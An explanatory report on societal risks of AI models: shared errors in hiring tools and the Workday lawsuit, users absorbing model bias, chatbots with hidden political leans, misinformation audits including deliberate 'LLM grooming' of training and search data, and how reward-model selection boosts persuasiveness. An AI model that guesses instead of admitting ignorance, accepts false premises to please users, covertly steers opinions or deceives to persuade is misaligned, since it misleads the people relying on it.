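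*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It compares this with a typical figure of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from older research on other questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. A person who checks one chatbot's forecast against two others gets little new information.

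Automated checks can miss errors that models share. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Graders most overrated models from their own company or family.

### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand. They counted the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models have in common, since any mistake by the human rater counts as an error by both models.

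They then simulated employers who all advertise the same job and interview the quarter of applicants their model ranks highest. Following Bommasani and colleagues, they measured the systemic exclusion rate:

systemic exclusion rate = applicants whom no employer interviews ÷ all applicants

If 20 employers used the same model to choose a quarter of applicants to interview, they would all reject the same 75 per cent. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20 per cent of applicants were rejected by all 20. If the employers chose applicants at random, the rate would be 0.3 per cent (0.75^20). Using a variety of models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but far from all of it. Some of the exclusion is justified because some résumés were a poor fit for the job, and the rate does not separate these from good applicants whom every model misjudged.

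The results changed when each employer could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one job. Applicants who found work under a single shared model tended to get jobs they liked better, because the same favoured people received several offers and could choose. Their average satisfaction with their jobs leaves out everyone who found no work, so it can rise even if the worst-off applicants gain nothing.

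In this simulation, employers were least likely to hire the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. These models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

A shared model also made persistence less useful. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work when employers chose at random, but only twice as likely when they all used the same model. This reduces the advantage of people with time to send many applications, but it also means that someone the model has misjudged cannot make up for it by applying for more jobs.

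### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known legal case about this risk concerns Workday, a company whose recruitment software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's platform and was rejected each time. According to Midpage (2024), a legal research service, he alleges that Workday's algorithms screened out applicants by race, age and disability. The software matches and ranks applications and is not a chatbot, but it raises the same question of what happens when many employers share one screening tool.

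A long run of rejections does not by itself prove that a shared tool caused them. If 100 employers independently rejected 95 per cent of similar applicants, an applicant would have a 0.6 per cent chance of being rejected by all of them. If the jobs were more competitive and each employer rejected 98 per cent, the chance would be 13 per cent.

Workday argued that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions. In 2024 the federal court in Northern California rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed the case to continue on the theory that it was the employers' agent. The court found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2026).

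In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age-discrimination claim against Workday. She treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single "unified policy", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday objected that the group might include millions of people. The judge replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," as quoted by the law firm Fisher Phillips. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

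More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If that is right, the case involves less of a monoculture than the plaintiffs suggest.

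Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday is in effect comparing against a baseline, but that comparison requires rejection rates for comparable jobs, which a list of personal experiences cannot supply. The data the plaintiffs obtained also omit applicants' ages, and the judge ruled that legal privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, as Law360 reported.

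The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

### From the model's bias to the user's

A human recruiter who makes the final decision could overrule a model's mistakes, but this works less well if the recruiter learns to make the same mistakes. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants that tested whether people learn a model's mistakes.

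In the first part of the study, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second at a time, and judged whether the faces in each group were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants showed a small bias, answering "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on these 5,000 answers. When shown 300 new groups, it answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96 per cent accurate and had almost no bias. Because the people's answers were inconsistent as well as slightly biased, the more common answer was the safer guess. The researchers also trained the system on random answers, 53 per cent of them "more sad", and it answered "more sad" every time.

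Next, 50 new people did the task. After some practice on their own, they answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. In each of the following 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the system's answer and could then change their own. When the system disagreed with them, they switched 33 per cent of the time. The share of "more sad" among their first answers, given before they saw the system's, rose from 51 per cent in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last, and was 56 per cent over the whole session. Participants were therefore learning the bias as well as copying individual answers.

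For comparison, the researchers repeated the chain with people in place of the AI system. Participants who had studied the first group's answers said "more sad" about 55 per cent of the time, so they did not clearly amplify the bias. A new group who saw these people's answers did not become measurably more biased. In two further versions, the researchers labelled the AI system as a person or the people as an AI system.

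| Source of the answers | Label | Switched after disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI system | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points (no clear change) |

Labelling the AI system as a person roughly halved the switching, while labelling people as AI nearly tripled it. Labelling the system as a person also reduced the learned bias but did not eliminate it. The difference between AI and human partners therefore arose both because the system's answers were more biased to begin with and because people gave more weight to answers they thought came from an AI.

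The researchers also ran an experiment with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it showed White men 85 per cent of the time. One hundred people repeatedly chose which of six individuals, of different races and genders, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. There was no such increase in a control group that saw abstract patterns instead. Each set of three pictures was on screen for only 1.5 seconds. The researchers did not test how long the effect lasted.

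### Why people may resist AI less

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies by Tomaino and S. Jung in which people were receptive to a chatbot that contradicted them, although human debate might lead us to expect resistance. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some thought they were talking to another participant and others knew they were talking to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies, which always opposed the participant's initial view.

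People who believed their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it could not really hold an opinion. There seemed little point in arguing, so people made fewer of the counterarguments that might have protected their own views.

A second explanation is that people trust AI. Tormala and Lu found that people were more open to messages opposing their views when the messages were labelled as coming from AI, which they saw as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them (described in Stanford, 2025). If people trust AI because they think it is neutral, revealing its bias should help, but if they simply don't bother to argue with it, they may need a reason to do so.

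### Chatbots with a hidden political lean

The face task in Glickman and Sharot's main experiment had correct answers, and the system gave only one-word verdicts. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in open conversation, on questions of political judgement. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly assigned each to a chatbot with a liberal lean, a conservative lean or no deliberate lean. All three chatbots were versions of GPT-3.5-turbo with different hidden instructions. Participants sent between three and 20 messages per task, about five on average.

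The first task was to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine and began by asking what the topic was. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot reduced support among both Democrats and Republicans, compared with the neutral one. It made the odds of a more conservative change of opinion about four times as high. The liberal chatbot had no extra effect on these topics, apparently because the supposedly neutral one also moved people in a liberal direction. On topics that conservatives usually support, the liberal chatbot reduced support in both parties, while the conservative one increased it only among Democrats, perhaps because Republicans had little room to move further.

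In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0 points. Nearly half of the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion.

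Only 54 per cent of people who used a biased chatbot recognised that it was biased, and recognising the bias made no detectable difference to how much the chatbot influenced them. People who said they knew more than average about AI were somewhat less affected in a few comparisons. Both results are weak evidence, because the groups were small and the researchers could not assign awareness or knowledge at random.

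Fisher and colleagues gave the chatbots hidden instructions on which side to take, so the bias was probably stronger than an ordinary user would encounter. The experiment did not include a human adviser with the same bias, so it shows that a biased chatbot can sway people but not that it sways them more than a biased person would. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

### Writing suggestions and hiring recommendations

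A model can also influence people while helping them write. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with suggestions from a model set up to favour one side. Both their texts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. In another 2023 study, Wambsganss and colleagues found no clear transfer of gender bias from a writing assistant to students' peer reviews. Fisher and colleagues, who cite both studies, call the evidence on such suggestions mixed. The results may differ because a suggestion that states an opinion gives the writer a position to adopt, while a subtle difference in wording may get lost in editing.

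The evidence on hiring is more worrying. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, 528 people chose between applicants for a range of jobs with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose applicants of different races at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90 per cent of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters with hiring targets to meet, so recruiters may behave differently. But if recruiters at many companies follow the same model this closely, their involvement does little to stop those companies from making the same mistakes.

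### When the model is right

People learn from accurate systems too. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, and worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one made large random errors. After working with the accurate algorithm, people's estimates were off by an average of 13.5 points, down from 15.0 before. The biased algorithm raised their average estimate by about 2 points.

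Compared with where participants started, the accurate algorithm improved their judgement about as much as the biased one distorted it. But participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

The benefit extends to strongly held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed them with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence tailored to each person's reasons, and their belief fell by about 20 per cent. The effect does not seem to depend on special trust in machines, because later research reported by PsyPost found that such conversations can reduce belief whether or not people recognise that they are talking to an AI. Labels mattered in the experiments with faces and in Tomaino's studies, so their importance may depend on how much evidence the AI provides.

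Wide use of a model spreads whatever people learn from it, including corrections to biases they already had. Whether the overall effect is good depends on how often the model is more accurate than its users, and on whether its remaining mistakes repeatedly affect the same people.

### The snowball argument

Glickman and Sharot describe their results as a "snowball effect", in which small errors grow into much larger ones. For a small human bias to keep growing in this way, several things have to be true:

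1. People's judgements contain a small bias.
2. A model trained on those judgements is more biased than they are.
3. People who use the model absorb some of its bias.
4. They keep the bias when they are no longer using the model.
5. Their later judgements make up enough of the data to affect the next model.
6. Each round adds more bias than people and developers remove.

The experiment with faces is the strongest evidence for the argument because it measured the first three steps in one chain, with a human comparison. However, Glickman and Sharot did not train a second system on the answers of the people who had used the first, and they leave open whether the learned bias lasts.

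Taori and Hashimoto's work on data feedback covers part of the fifth step, but the models in their set-up didn't influence anyone. Fisher and colleagues measured only the third step, using a bias that came from instructions rather than training.

The sixth step depends on two quantities. Let a be the factor by which a model multiplies the bias in its data, and s the share of the model's bias that its users absorb. If all the new data come from these users, and nobody corrects anything, then:

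bias in the next round = a × s × bias in this round

The bias grows only if a × s is greater than 1, where a is the system's bias divided by the original bias in people, and s is the share of the system's bias that new users pick up. In the experiment with faces, the bias was 3.1 points in people and 15.3 in the system, so a was about 5. New users then shifted by 6.4 points, so s was about 0.42. The product is about 2, so one round doubled the bias.

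Results from other tasks give less reason to expect bias to grow. In the main experiment with dots, people absorbed only about 8 per cent of the biased algorithm's error, and about 20 per cent in a follow-up where they worked with that algorithm alone. Seeing the generated pictures of financial managers moved people's choices about a ninth of the way towards the generator's. At these rates, a model would have to multiply the bias in its data between five and 12 times to keep it from shrinking. The fivefold amplification in the experiment with faces came from unusually noisy data, and it cannot continue for long, because a system cannot answer "more sad" more than 100 per cent of the time.

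People could absorb a larger share of a model's bias with longer use, since the bias in the experiment with faces was still rising when the session ended. Developers also intervene between rounds, sometimes enough to reverse a bias, as in the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, where most of the newer models favoured Black applicants. But if many companies make the same correction, any overcorrection will also be correlated across their models.

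## False answers to ordinary questions

A chatbot can spread misinformation without anyone intending it, for example by giving the wrong death toll when someone asks about an earthquake, or the wrong address when someone asks where to log in to a bank. This is different from writing persuasive falsehoods on instruction. The false answer is also more likely to be read than a false post on a crowded forum, which has to compete for attention, because people who ask a question almost always read the answer.

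These errors have four main causes. A model may make up an answer when it lacks the information, repeat false claims from web search results, answer as if a false premise in the question were true, or answer a question about an event before reliable reports exist. A single wrong answer can have several of these causes.

### Guessing

A model generates text by predicting which tokens are likely to come next, so it can produce a birth date for an obscure mayor even if its training text didn't contain one. The invented date looks just like a real one. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations.

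Part of the reason lies in how developers test their models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores better. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that this reinforces overconfidence during post-training. Their own test takes off a point for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, then:

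value of a guess under the usual marking = p

value of a guess with the penalty = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Tests usually don't deduct points for wrong answers, so even a wild guess can raise a model's score. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, guessing helps on average only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched this test with about 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It measures guessing as follows, under the name "hallucination rate":

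guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In October 2026 this rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November it was 59 per cent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

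That doesn't mean 59 per cent of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong, because the rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. For some models, the published scores are enough to work out what happens to 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
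| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher guessing rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers because it knows more. It gives about 10 more wrong answers than Gemini 4 Argon, but also about 31 more correct ones. Argon is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A wrong answer about a medicine dose could easily do that much harm, but a wrong answer to a quiz question probably wouldn't.

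Results also depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent later the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. On Artificial Analysis's test, the same model guessed on half the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

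### Repeating a false source

A chatbot with web access can look up information that its model cannot supply. The software runs a search and adds text from some of the results to the model's input, and the model then writes its reply. If the pages are unreliable, the reply may also be unreliable.

When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as fact, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Gemini linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information.

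NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat claims it has already found to be false. The ten leading chatbots did so 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later, according to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28 per cent for 11 chatbots in January 2026.

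Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that the increase up to 2025 came after developers had given chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Suppose a chatbot declines 30 of 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and repeats a falsehood in 20. A later version answers all 100, 65 correctly and 35 with falsehoods. Correct and false answers have both increased. The false share of answers given has risen from 29 to 35 per cent, a much smaller change than the rise from 20 to 35 per cent of all questions asked.

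The chatbots also differed widely. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 Claude repeated 10 per cent of the falsehoods, Gemini 17 per cent and Perplexity almost half, although Perplexity had debunked all those it was given a year earlier. NewsGuard uses only about ten false claims in each round and replaces them as the news changes, so some of the change between rounds may come from the choice of claims. It also presents each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request for content promoting it. The requests for content are not ordinary questions, so the totals probably overstate how often an ordinary user would get a false answer, even on these topics.

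### Accepting a false premise

A question such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" assumes that Ukraine bombed it. A model may answer as if that were true, partly because post-training rewards replies that people like, and people often like agreement.

In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested whether six popular chatbots with web access would repeat foreign propaganda without being asked to produce it. For each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, they asked one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). One question concerned a monastery that Russia had shelled in June. Pro-Kremlin outlets had blamed Ukraine, but every chatbot that received the question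 rejected its premise.

Some of the failures were partial. Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, which many readers would never reach.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user asks them to look at the evidence again. However, a user who already believes the premise has little reason to ask.

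### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, warned that the network seemed to target chatbots more than human readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports. The non-profit called the tactic "LLM grooming". If enough copies of a false story are online, developers may collect them as training data, or chatbots may find them when they search.

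NewsGuard then tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 34 per cent of replies, debunked them in 48 per cent and gave no answer in 18 per cent, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

A later study found much less repetition. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions about pro-Kremlin stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5 per cent of replies repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked websites. UTS (2025) describes these results as meagre support for the grooming theory. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the failures to "data voids", topics on which a search finds few reliable sources. If a false story is too obscure for major news outlets to discuss, the only pages about it may be those that promote it.

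Neither test shows how the falsehoods reached the chatbots. NewsGuard chose stories from the network, but the network copies its material, so a chatbot could have found the same story where it first appeared. Alyukov and colleagues used few questions and call their audit preliminary. The evidence for grooming would be stronger if a model repeated the network's stories with web search switched off, or despite plenty of reliable coverage.

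In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often in data voids, where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and others also found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data can greatly improve its answers.

But earlier research cited in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) suggests that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. Lawfare describes how Storm-1516, another Russian operation, spreads its stories across so many sites that they eventually appear in search results. It seems most likely that planting falsehoods can work, but mainly on subjects that reliable outlets have ignored.

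Chatbots' answers also depend on the language of the question. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, reported a NewsGuard audit of seven languages that found failure rates above 50 per cent in Russian and Chinese, though it counted refusals to answer as failures. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. Similar patterns appeared in other countries with little media freedom, so a government that controls its press may influence chatbots without targeting them.

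### Answering too early

Breaking news creates a data void that may last for hours or days. The EBU and BBC study provides some evidence of how chatbots handle fast-moving stories. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries gave the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, all drawn from questions audiences had asked. The journalists worked in 14 languages, told the chatbots to use reporting from their own broadcasters where possible, and graded 2,709 answers.

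Forty-five per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, followed by problems with accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three chatbots had them in 30 to 37 per cent.

Leaving sourcing aside, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The earthquake had happened two months earlier, but officials had revised the death toll many times, so a chatbot could easily find an old figure. Chatbots also had trouble with a question that did not depend on changing figures, "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", with significant problems in 40 per cent of answers.

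Chatbots can give worse answers in the first hours after an event. On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that Kirk was fine and that the video of the shooting had been edited as a joke.

On 14 December 2025, a bystander named Ahmed al-Ahmed took a gun from one of the people attacking a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. A newly created website posing as a news outlet credited the act to an invented man, "Edward Crabtree", and Grok repeated the name. Grok also described footage of the rescue as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree.

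People also spread false rumours after both attacks. Grok's errors may matter more than ordinary rumours because people use Grok to check what they have just seen. A wrong reply can make them believe a rumour they had doubted, or doubt a true report.

In the first hour of a news story, the best answer is often that nobody knows yet, but chatbots rarely decline to answer. In the EBU study they refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in an earlier round by the BBC alone. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent on the BBC's own questions. The EBU was still using the 45 per cent figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although developers had released many new models by then.

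### Wrong login addresses

A chatbot's guess can also help a fraudster who had no part in producing it. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to the websites of 50 brands. The models named 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, five belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked (registered but not in use) or inactive.

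Anyone can register a domain that has no owner, so an attacker who found out which addresses a model tends to invent could set up fake login pages there. People who would be suspicious of an email telling them to log in may be less suspicious of an address they asked for. If the model gives many people the same wrong address, one fake page could deceive all of them.

About a third of the domains were wrong, but the share of wrong replies may have been smaller, because Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models named it. Web search should prevent many of these guesses, but a chatbot that searches the web can still draw on false sources. Netcraft also found that Perplexity had directed a user to a fake page for the American bank Wells Fargo. Ordinary search engines have a similar weakness, since fraudsters have long bought advertisements that lead to fake login pages.

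### Why the percentages can't be compared

The main audits use different questions and count different things as failures:

| Audit | Questions | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, mid-2025 | 30 news questions from real audiences | Answers with any significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Prompts about 10 known falsehoods | Replies that repeat the falsehood | More than 28% |
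| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 questions about 15 state-backed falsehoods | Replies that do not fully debunk the falsehood | About 25% |
| Artificial Analysis, autumn 2026 | Difficult questions of fact | Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 4% to 59% |

A chatbot can rank very differently from one audit to another. In mid-2025 Gemini did worst in the EBU study, mainly because of missing or incorrect sources. Two months later it was second best at avoiding the false claims in NewsGuard's audit. These results are compatible, because Gemini could usually avoid repeating well-known false claims and still be bad at showing where its information came from.

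These figures don't show how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use. Measuring that would require checking a random sample of real conversations, which the companies rarely share. Google complained that the questions in the NPR test were "rare" and not representative of normal use. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as an overall error rate, but a test of known falsehoods has to include questions about them.

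### What people would have read instead

NPR's test also put the same 30 questions to four search engines. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. By this measure, chatbots failed less often. If anything, the comparison favored the search engines, because a user may click on a false link even when a reliable one appears below it. Chatbots and search engines pointed to state-controlled or state-aligned media at similar rates.

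The AI summaries that now appear above many search results debunked most of the falsehoods, but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries usually debunked the false story, while those in Microsoft's Bing usually did not. NPR also cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries had no support in the sources cited. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

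Professional news has errors too. In a study published in 2005, the journalism researcher Scott Maier asked sources for stories in 14 American newspapers to check those stories, and they found errors in 61 per cent. Like the EBU's journalists, they could object to matters of judgement as well as wrong facts, but the two groups used different standards. The EBU's journalists did not grade human-written articles in the same way, so the EBU study can't show whether chatbots are less accurate than the news they summarise.

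The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback estimated in 2025 that misinformation made up about 20 per cent of the posts it sampled on TikTok, 11 per cent on X and 2 per cent on LinkedIn. It searched for posts on subjects that attract misinformation, such as health and the war in Ukraine, so the percentages across all posts are probably much lower.

Whether chatbots amplify misinformation depends on what they replace. Asking a chatbot about a Russian hoax may well be better than skimming search results, but it may be worse than reading a full report from a careful news organisation, particularly if the story is only an hour old.

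### How many people get news from chatbots

Across 48 countries and territories, 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Among people under 35, the figure is 16 per cent. Use doubled in South Korea, Greece and Spain but did not increase in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Social media and video networks are still more widely used for news, at 54 per cent.

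A survey by the British regulator Ofcom gives a higher figure for Britain, where one in five people use AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). The figures may differ because the surveys define use differently. Someone who reads the AI summary above search results might count as using AI for news without opening a chatbot.

In BBC research from 2025, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. In the same research, 42 per cent said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors, even though the source might have reported the story correctly.

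## How persuasive generated arguments are compared with human ones

The chatbots in those audits gave false answers to people who wanted accurate information. A campaigner or propagandist can also instruct a chatbot to argue for one side. The persuasiveness of its arguments affects one term in the formula for total harm, the chance that an item works. If generated arguments change more minds than human ones, harm can rise even when the amount of content stays the same.

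Early comparisons found little difference in persuasiveness between generated messages and human ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled such studies and put the models' average advantage at 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Larger experiments with newer models and live conversations have since found a clear advantage for AI.

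### Measuring a persuasive effect

In a typical experiment, people rate how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign some of them to a persuasive conversation and the rest to a control group, which may chat about a neutral subject. Everyone then rates the statement again.

persuasive effect = average agreement after the persuasive conversation − average agreement in the control group

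Because chance decides who joins which group, the two groups would probably have given similar answers if nobody had tried to persuade them.

An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. It doesn't mean that 10 per cent of people changed sides. Some researchers report the change in the share of people who support a policy, which can give a much larger number for the same conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot argued with people about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One conversation moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 12 per cent of the scale's range. On a yes-or-no measure of support for one version of the policy, the shift was 21 percentage points.

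### Persuasion and deception

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation avoids that process by deceiving them. A measured persuasive effect can include both. If a chatbot cites an invented statistic and a reader changes their mind, the experiment records the same result as if the statistic were real. Researchers can tell the two apart only by checking what the chatbot wrote.

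### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. A model with web access then checked the 466,769 factual claims the chatbots made. On a sample of messages, its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

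Conversation itself made a difference. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several ways of making the conversations more persuasive:

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training (projected) | 10.6 points | 1.6 points |
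| Reward model selects replies, open models | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Reward model selects replies, leading companies' models | 9.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Personalisation | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |

The reward model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and the reward model selected one. This kind of further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A group with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using a large company's model or getting past its safeguards. Training models to imitate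 successful conversations produced no clear gain.

The companies' own post-training also affected how persuasive their models were. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.8 points and its August 2024 version scored 8.6, although the two were probably the same size.

Personalisation had a small effect, with no method adding more than 1 point. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases their age, gender and political views. This is evidence against the fear, familiar from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, that personal data makes political messages far more persuasive. However, even a chatbot without the data could respond to what the person typed, so the experiment doesn't show how a tailored conversation compares with one leaflet sent to everybody.

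### Information density

The instruction to use facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It raised the persuasive effect by 27 per cent compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views.

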